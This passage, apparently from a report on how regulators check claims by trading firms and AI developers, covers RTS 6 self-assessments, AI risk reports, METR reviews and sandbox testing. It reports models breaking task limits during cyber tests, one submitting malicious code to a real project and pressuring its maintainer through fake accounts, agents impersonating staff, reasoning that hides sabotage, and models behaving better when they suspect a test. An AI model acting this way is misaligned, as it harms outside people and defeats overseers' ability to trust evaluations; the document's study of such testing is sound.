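Under Article 9 of RTS 6, a firm must assess itself every year and issue a validation report. The assessment covers its trading systems, algorithms and strategies, governance and approval arrangements, business continuity plans, and overall compliance with EU law on algorithmic trading. The firm's risk managers are primarily responsible for the work. Internal auditors review it where the firm has them, and senior management must approve it. Several departments therefore see the report before the regulator does, but all of them are part of the firm.

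The FCA used these documents in its 2025 review of ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It chose large, medium and small firms and read each one's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents. It considered whether the firm had addressed every part of RTS 6, how good the self-assessment was, and what evidence supported the conclusions. It then requested data and held meetings about areas it had identified from the documents. The FCA does not mention running any algorithm itself or comparing the firms' documents with exchange records.

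The FCA found that some firms had left whole requirements out of their self-assessments, such as those on outsourcing IT and training compliance staff. It also found weaknesses in both areas during the same review. It doesn't say whether the same firms were involved, but a reviewer who finds a requirement missing has good reason to check that area first.

RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. Compliance staff at some firms knew enough to question developers closely about how a program would behave on the market, but some had only a weak grasp of the controls that block bad orders. Where compliance staff could not challenge the firm's traders, their approval of a self-assessment added little assurance.

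If a trading firm relied on its vendor's simulation tests, it is repeating the vendor's claim when it writes "the algorithm has passed simulation testing" in its self-assessment, and the regulator may not supervise that vendor. ESMA still considers the trading firm fully responsible. The firm's contract with the vendor should let it examine the data, test documents and records, and stop the algorithm without the vendor's permission. A reviewer can ask to see that clause and ask whether the firm has ever used it.

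The FCA also found firms whose practice was better than their paperwork. Some tested their algorithms but had no formal written testing policy. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, though some had not documented who was in charge of those controls. A missing document is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that the work was not done.

Self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018. Some firms had paid outside auditors to check theirs, which often led to a list of corrections. The FCA gave each firm individual feedback and, where appropriate, obtained attestations that the firm would make progress. Its published findings give the number of firms only as "some", "many" or "most", so a reader cannot tell whether two firms skipped a requirement or four.

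In February 2026 ESMA called for a format that would make such omissions obvious. It wants firms to state whether they comply with each relevant article of RTS 6 and to give a clear rationale for their overall conclusion. A firm that decides a required order control does not suit its business should justify that in the self-assessment too. A supervisor could then find a missing answer in minutes and compare firms' answers on the same article.

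Firms count their trading strategies differently, so a self-assessment that covers "all our strategies" means different things at different firms. Some treat trading in many products and venues as a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands. To make this consistent, ESMA also defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a particular trading objective and results in observable behaviour.

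ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as a non-binding tool for national supervisors in the EU, so it does not apply to the British firms that the FCA reviewed. A firm can also write "compliant" beside every article without having done the required work.

### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

AI developers produce several kinds of documents. A *system card* covers one model at its release, whereas a *risk report* covers a group of models over a period, sometimes including models that only the company's staff use. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI companies did.

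Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has features of a safety case. It is 186 pages long, and Anthropic publishes a new edition every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covers the dangers of misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outline on the forum LessWrong, calls the misalignment part the most formal of the three.

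The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act harmfully without anyone noticing. Claim 3 is that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Later claims concern whether the company's monitoring and other precautions would limit the harm if a model were misaligned. A separate section lists limitations.

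This layout lets a reviewer test each step of the argument separately. Claim 3, for example, has four supporting claims, and Anthropic words each of them more cautiously than the conclusion. It finds severe misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones, but only "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with deliberately bad training and the training the models actually received. Four moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they are at least partly independent.

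For illustration, suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a model is misaligned in this way, and each piece of evidence halves the odds. Four independent pieces reduce them to 1 to 64. If all four have the same blind spot, they count for little more than one piece, and the odds stay near 1 to 8. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This could be a shared blind spot, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could make several of these pieces of evidence unreliable at once.

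The claims in AI documents are also often vague, a problem the FCA did not have. RTS 6 sets a figure for the stress test, so a reviewer can check whether the firm reached it. It is harder to think of an observation that would refute "expected harm from known misalignment is low". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of their systems are too general to verify or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on investigations with the evaluation group METR, wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing and publishing concrete evidence. That is sensible advice for scientists, but a regulator still has to deal with the claims it receives, and can ask the developer to restate them in a form that evidence could contradict.

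### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using a version with five passages Anthropic had withheld from the public, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

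METR's review of the misalignment section of the August risk report followed on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

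METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. But METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

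These judgements are compatible, because a model can have bad tendencies and still be too weak to cause a catastrophe. However, they rely mainly on a limit claim, which is the hardest kind to establish and the quickest to go out of date. Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased system, Model 2, which the company considered a "noticeable improvement" on Claude Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. The August assessment covered Model 2, but for each more capable successor Anthropic would need either to show again that the model could not do serious harm or to produce better evidence about its safeguards.

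The internal version contained examples that the public version left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. To Anthropic's credit, it showed METR the unfavourable examples and did not use its power to remove the criticism. A regulator should not have to depend on a developer's cooperation, and would want a right to see the internal version.

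METR had much more access for its next two publications, both dated 5 November. Anthropic shared the private version of its risk report and extensive other internal data on how far AI was speeding up its research. The company treats progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to help as a sign that the risk may be growing. In August it judged that its models had not doubled the pace, though with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

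Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind that second judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what is missing. METR reports that even with the full data, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

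### The fourth incident

A request for raw data can expose an error before the reviewer has read any of the data. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed this could have happened.

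Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, but the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another case as serious.

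The July announcement correctly reported three incidents in the transcripts Anthropic had searched, but Anthropic had chosen those transcripts in a way that missed a fourth. Nothing in the announcement would have led a careful reader to it. When a developer reports a count of incidents, a reviewer should ask how it selected the records, and then request some from outside the selection. The second, much larger search is better evidence, although a company that uses its own model to look for that model's misconduct is still relying on the model.

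### The EU AI Office's first information requests

METR's access depended on Anthropic's agreement, but a regulator can have a legal right to request access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), its powers include requesting documents, obtaining access to models to evaluate them, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

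Article 91 of the Act is the legal basis for the requests. Under the text in DATUREX's *Art. 91 AI Act*, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already require it to keep, and for any additional information needed to assess whether it complies. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 adds duties, such as evaluating models and reporting serious incidents, for those whose models have "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it sends a request. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request if it gives reasons.

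The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The questions covered how the companies protect their models and deal with copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their Article 55 duties.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from the requests that the AI Office expected providers to have already worked out which rules applied to them, written the documentation, and either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to comply. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so this account comes from the providers' side. If the inference is right, the requests also tested whether a company could produce a document that the law required it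 to have. A provider that needed weeks to write one would have shown that the document did not exist in August.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

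A developer's answers about incidents are easier to check against outside records than its answers about policies. If a model broke into another organisation's system, that organisation may have its own logs, which the Commission can compare with the developer's account. The AI Office has also opened channels that could bring in such evidence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a complaint tool for the public, a secure tool for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models.

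Some campaigners think the EU still relies too much on what providers say about themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a company has used and what its evaluations found. They also want the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

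### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress

A reviewer can sometimes learn something by comparing two public statements. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress in AI, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt covered the report in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The laboratory's internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

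The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements are in tension, but they do not strictly contradict each other. They may refer to different periods, since the interview came several weeks later. They may also refer to different quantities. A laboratory that releases models more often can still see its capability index climb at the same yearly rate if each release adds less. AI could also have contributed a great deal to the gains without any visible speed-up if progress from other sources was slowing down.

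The two accounts conflict most over the reasons for success. If Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" included Argon, the laboratory credited computing power and organisation for that model in October, and its chief gave AI much of the credit in November. Both could be partly right, but someone who read only one would misjudge how much each factor contributed. The accounts also had different audiences. "No significant speed-up" reassures people who worry about AI development running out of control, while investors and customers may prefer to hear that the company's AI is helping to improve itself.

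A regulator could settle much of this by asking which models and months each statement referred to, and by requesting the index scores up to the end of November, the computing power used for each model, and the current share of code changes that needed a person. If the index had turned sharply upwards since October, the two statements would be consistent. Otherwise, Google DeepMind would need to explain what its chief meant by a major factor. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that even with full data, people might still disagree about how much of the progress was due to AI.

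### When the documents are consistent and false

Cross-reading exposes a false claim only when something in the documents doesn't match. At ITG, a reviewer who read the written rules for the secret trading desk and then interviewed the executive in charge would have got the same false account from both. Only access records for the live order feeds, or someone who used those feeds, would have contradicted it.

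Documents can also be false when everyone is honest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. If an employee had written in the sixth month that the screening was in place, the statement would have been sincere and would have matched the company's other documents. Colleagues who believed the same thing would have confirmed it in interviews. The direct way to find such a gap is to send the system material that the classifier should stop and check whether the classifier stops it.

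## Testing in a sandbox

Regulators can test a whole system as directly as they can test a single classifier. In a sandbox test, they give the system tasks in a controlled environment and record what it does. This makes them much less reliant on the developer's description, but the result depends heavily on the test's setup.

### Building a test

The testers first turn the claim into tasks. Suppose a developer writes that its model "cannot break into a typical company network without expert help". The testers have to decide what a typical network looks like, what counts as breaking in, and how much help is expert help. They might build ten practice networks, hide a file in each, and count a break-in when the model retrieves the file. Each of these choices narrows the claim, so it is better to settle them with the developer before the test than to argue about them afterwards.

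The testers should also set the pass mark in advance. Otherwise, if a model gets into two networks out of ten, the developer can point to the eight failures and a critic to the two successes. The regulator might decide that one success refutes a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but require 95 successes in 100 to support a claim that a product works reliably.

Testers then have to set the environment, the tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts. They also have to choose whether to leave the safeguards on, which depends on the claim. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which AI models trade. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to keep offering both to buy and to sell, and in 10 of 30 sessions it traded with itself, which the simulator counts as misconduct. When they added a check that rejected such orders, it no longer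 traded with itself, but it still sent 16 orders that the check rejected. The controls also cut its legitimate trading by about 15 per cent. A regulator who tested only with the check on would learn that the check worked, but not how the model behaves without it.

Before the real runs, someone should confirm that each task can be solved, for example by having an expert complete it. Otherwise a model's failure may only reflect a broken task. If the task is to find a hidden file, a program can check afterward whether the model found it, but a person should read some of the records to see how, because the model may have found a copy that the testers left in the wrong folder.

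The testers need to keep the tasks secret from the developer. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of a certain kind of task, and its developer has trained it on 30 of the 100 tasks in the test. The model may solve all 30 and 28 of the other 70, for a score of 58. If the pass mark is 50, the model passes, though it would probably have scored about 40 without the leak. A developer claiming that its model can't do something wants a low score, so it could train the model to refuse or fail the particular tasks in the test.

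Test tasks are hard to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can record everything the testers send. The regulator can run the model on its own machines, write new tasks for every test, or require the developer not to keep such records.

### Conformance tests and simulated markets

A trading firm has to answer two questions about a new algorithm. The simpler one is whether it works with the trading venue's systems, which a *conformance test* checks. The firm connects the algorithm to the venue's test system, sends the kinds of order it will use, and checks that the venue handles them correctly and that the algorithm reads the venue's data correctly. Under RTS 6, firms must do this before they deploy or materially update an algorithm, and again when the venue materially changes its own systems. The result is close to a yes or no. But an algorithm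 can pass and still be dangerous, because a venue will accept ten thousand correctly formatted orders that the firm never meant to send.

To find out how the program behaves in a difficult market, the firm has to simulate one. It can make prices jump, make other traders withdraw their orders, or cut off a data feed, and see whether the program stops, carries on sensibly or makes matters worse. ESMA considers the stress test of message volume fairly easy to run, but the full cycle, from generating an order to processing the completed trade, much harder to test. For the full cycle it asks only for "a reasonable level of assurance".

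Many firms also use *historical replay*, in which they feed the program recorded prices and calculate how much its orders would have made or lost. Replay is inexpensive and uses real data. But the recorded prices do not include any effect the program's orders would have had on the market, because the program was not trading when they were recorded.

Suppose a program has to buy 50,000 shares, and the market record used in the test shows 5,000 on offer at $10.00. The program buys them, but a second later the record again shows 5,000 at $10.00, because nobody bought the first lot on the day the record was made. After ten rounds the program appears to have bought all 50,000 shares at $10.00. In a live market, sellers would probably have noticed the demand and raised their prices. If each lot had cost one cent more per share than the last, the average price would have been $10.045 and the order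 would have cost $2,250 more.

The missing reaction from other traders matters more to the regulator than the extra cost, which falls on the firm. A claim that an algorithm will not contribute to disorderly trading is about its effect on other people's trading, and a replay leaves that effect out.

Some simulators let prices react to the tested trader's orders. Nandi and colleagues ran the same sessions with prices that the trader could not affect and with prices that responded to the balance of buy and sell orders. Claude Haiku 5.5, which had to buy a fixed quantity, completed about 60 per cent of its order overall. Its completion rate was about 3 percentage points lower when prices reacted.

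The size of the simulated market's reaction is an assumption, and it can be badly wrong. When the researchers fitted their simulator to one day's trading in five Nasdaq shares, the same imbalance of orders predicted a price move about fifteen times as large in Microsoft as in Amazon, relative to each share's usual gap between buying and selling prices. A firm that builds its own simulator also chooses how the simulated market reacts. A regulator should ask for the firm's assumptions as well as its results, and ask it to repeat the test under harsher assumptions.

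No simulator contains the traders that the algorithm will trade against in the live market, so firms finish with a staged release. RTS 6 requires a firm to set limits in advance on the number of instruments the new algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up and the venues it may use. The firm then compares the live results with the simulation and raises the limits if the two match.

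A small sandbox trial can catch errors that appear at any order size, such as a misread price feed. It is much weaker at showing how the program's own orders affect prices, which replay also misses. An order for 100 shares barely moves the price, so it is poor evidence of what an order for 50,000 would do. The trial may also run only in calm weeks. Firms still have to increase order sizes gradually and monitor the results, with staff ready to switch the program off.

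### Government testing before release

Governments have begun to test AI models before the public can use them. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the framework by the deadline and was discussing next steps. The tests measure how well the most capable models can carry out cyberattacks.

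Under the order, the government can access a model up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but developers may not feel free to refuse. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. By early November the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge how demanding the tests are, or what a developer means if it says a model passed them.

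The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023, has published much more about its methods. It can ask developers to switch off their filters on cyber requests, so that its tests measure the model's abilities alone. For a recent investigation it also had the full written reasoning of every model it analysed, which let it find mismatches that a tester who saw only a model's presentation of its work would have missed. In one test, AISI found that when Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued sabotage that was already under way, its reasoning did not match its presentation of the work in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two older Claude models.

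AISI sometimes tests models before they are finished. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a pre-release version of a Claude model, using simulated work that the tested models could not reliably tell from real use. But testers sometimes have only a few days, which limits how many approaches they can try, and the developer may keep changing the model afterwards.

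AISI cannot demand better terms. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. AISI's own *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". A developer that expects a bad result can therefore decline or delay the test. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has a legal power to obtain access to models.

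Countries are still working out common methods. An international network of such institutes, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### The July 2026 incident

That same month, on 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, then found that models under test had been acting against real people and organisations for several days.

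AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which a model practises attacks. It asked seven models to find a protected piece of data and ran the test 122 times in total. In 10 runs, a model took actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

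In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant.

AISI had deliberately given the model internet access so that it could download tools, as a human attacker would, so the model did not escape from its sandbox. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that this access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters. It had not told the models to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and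 did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, so the alarm came from general network monitoring.

The model broke the limits of the exercise partly because of mistakes in the task. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it seem that no solution existed within those limits. But the model also broke the limits in runs where it had everything it needed.

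The runs also affected one another. One copy of the model left public messages and accounts behind, and later copies found and used them. A tester who counted the 43 runs as 43 independent trials would therefore overestimate how much evidence they provide.

The runs in this incident are strong evidence against the claim that the underlying model can be trusted to stay within the limits of its task. Because the public products' filters were off, the runs would neither support nor refute a claim by Anthropic that Fable 5's filters block such attacks.

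### Replaying the incident

Mythos 5 may have believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. Its written reasoning called the people it was targeting "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI by replaying the incident with changes.

During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added text implying or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. A separate tool simulated the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

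With 16 such statements in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet with about four statements, when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it answered more than half the time that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. Regulators who question a model about its conduct, as they would question a firm's staff, may therefore get correct answers that are a poor guide to what the model does in the middle of a long task.

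Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, because its bad arguments always favoured carrying on. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a machine, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers suspect the cause was training that rewards finished tasks, but they admit that their evidence is indirect, since they did not have the details of the training.

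### Newer models attacked less

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. When a model did not try, the researchers searched its written reasoning for the main cause.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
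|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the scores do not mean the same thing. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles to attacking, so it might attack if that were easier.

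The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45 per cent of the time, and the newer models did so much more reliably. The newer models may have better values, or they may behave better when they think someone is grading them. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently tell which. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

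Suspicion can also make a model attack more freely than it would in real life, because it thinks the websites and people around it are imaginary and expects no one to get hurt. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included statements that its tool results were fabricated. It was right, so its 32 per cent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

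### Volkswagen and the road test

Regulators have encountered a product that behaved well only when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test, turned the emission controls fully on for it, and cut them back on the road. The software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory.

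Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. A third car, made by BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the road-testing method was not at fault. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in a laboratory. Those measurements were accurate, so repeating the standard test would not have revealed the excess emissions.

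Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. The California Air Resources Board then changed the laboratory test to run one part of the standard drive repeatedly, and emissions rose as the test went on. The company admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

The software detected the laboratory as well as the driving pattern, so keeping the pattern secret would not have been enough. Testers of AI models face the same difficulty if their practice networks look artificial. They can use California's method of changing something that should not affect behaviour and checking whether it does. For example, they could run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test.

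Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software, so investigators could look for the people who ordered it, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anybody at the developer intending it. A developer could therefore honestly deny any deception and still be wrong about how its model will behave. The equivalent of the road test is to compare the model's behaviour under test with its behaviour in ordinary use. A regulator can attach a meter to a car, but for this comparison it needs records that mostly belong to the developer and its customers.

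### Realism and containment

A sealed sandbox protects outsiders but removes resources that a real user or attacker would have. Without internet access, a model may fail because it cannot download a common tool, so testers may underestimate its abilities. The model may also infer that it is being tested if a well-known website is missing or poorly imitated. Open internet access avoids both problems but puts outsiders at risk.

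Testers who choose to isolate a system need to check that it is isolated. The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September came from misconfigured tests, all built by one outside partner. In October, agents in an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents accessed no private data.

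AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after July and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), staff now restrict internet access more tightly and monitor tests as they run, and they have reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. In August, AISI said that designers should assume a capable model may go beyond its task. In October, it said that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026).

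These changes protect strangers but do not solve the problem of realism. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because the model suspected it was in a simulation so often that the researchers did not trust the results.

The balance between realism and containment should depend on the claim. To measure whether a model can break into a network, testers can seal the environment and load the tools in advance. The model may detect that it is being tested, but this has a limited effect on the result as long as it still attempts the task. A claim about conduct, such as "the model respects the limits of its task", needs a setting that the model treats as real. Testers can use convincing copies of real services, tasks drawn from ordinary work and a monitor that can stop the run. Alongside the model's score, they should also publish how often it identified the situation as a possible test, as Järviniemi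 and colleagues did, so that a regulator does not mistake caution under observation for good behaviour.

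## What test results prove about ability and inability

A sandbox test gives the regulator a count of successes and failures. If the system never succeeded, its developer may want to conclude that it cannot do the task. How well the failures support that conclusion depends on how many attempts were made, how varied they were, and how good the testers were at getting the system to perform.

### What a run of failures rules out

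Suppose a system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after *n* failures, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The result is called the 95 per cent upper bound. It is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

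| Attempts, all failures | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

After 100 failures, the true success rate could still be almost 3 per cent. If it were higher, a run of 100 failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below 3 per cent also depends on what the regulator had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95 per cent.

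The same formula gives the number of attempts testers need. A system that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so testers who stop there would miss the ability more than a third of the time. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 95 per cent.

Whether a 1 per cent success rate matters depends on how often someone can try. An attacker with automated tools may make hundreds of attempts and need only one to work. Suppose a regulator wants good evidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding even once. The success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.105 per cent. To support that, the testers would need about 2,840 attempts without a success, roughly 28 times as many as the attacker has.

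The calculation works best when an inspector can draw cases at random from a complete record, such as a trading firm's orders. If a branch of a program runs on 0.4 per cent of orders, as Citadel Securities' FastFill did, an inspector needs about 748 random orders for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Nobody has a complete record of the dangerous things people might ask an AI model to do, so testers have to invent the tasks.

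### Repeating one task says little about others

Suppose testers build ten practice networks, let a model attack each of them 30 times, and record 300 failures. These results don't justify looking up 300 in the table and reporting a success rate below 1 per cent, because the model might always break into one in ten networks of this kind and never into the rest. In that case, the testers would still have a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of randomly choosing ten networks that the model can't break into, and so of seeing 300 failures.

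For a claim about networks in general, the testers have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is 26 per cent. The repeats measure how much luck affects the result on each network. But testers who can do 300 runs and want to support a broad claim would learn more by attacking 300 different networks once each.

Even 300 networks would not be a random sample of those that companies use. The same few people would have built them, probably with software they know well, and no formula corrects for what the builders did not think of.

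The tasks also have to be hard enough. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR (2026) concluded that these tasks could not set an upper bound, and that it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement drew on the trend in earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and mistakes METR had seen, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue in an open-ended task.

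### Under-elicitation

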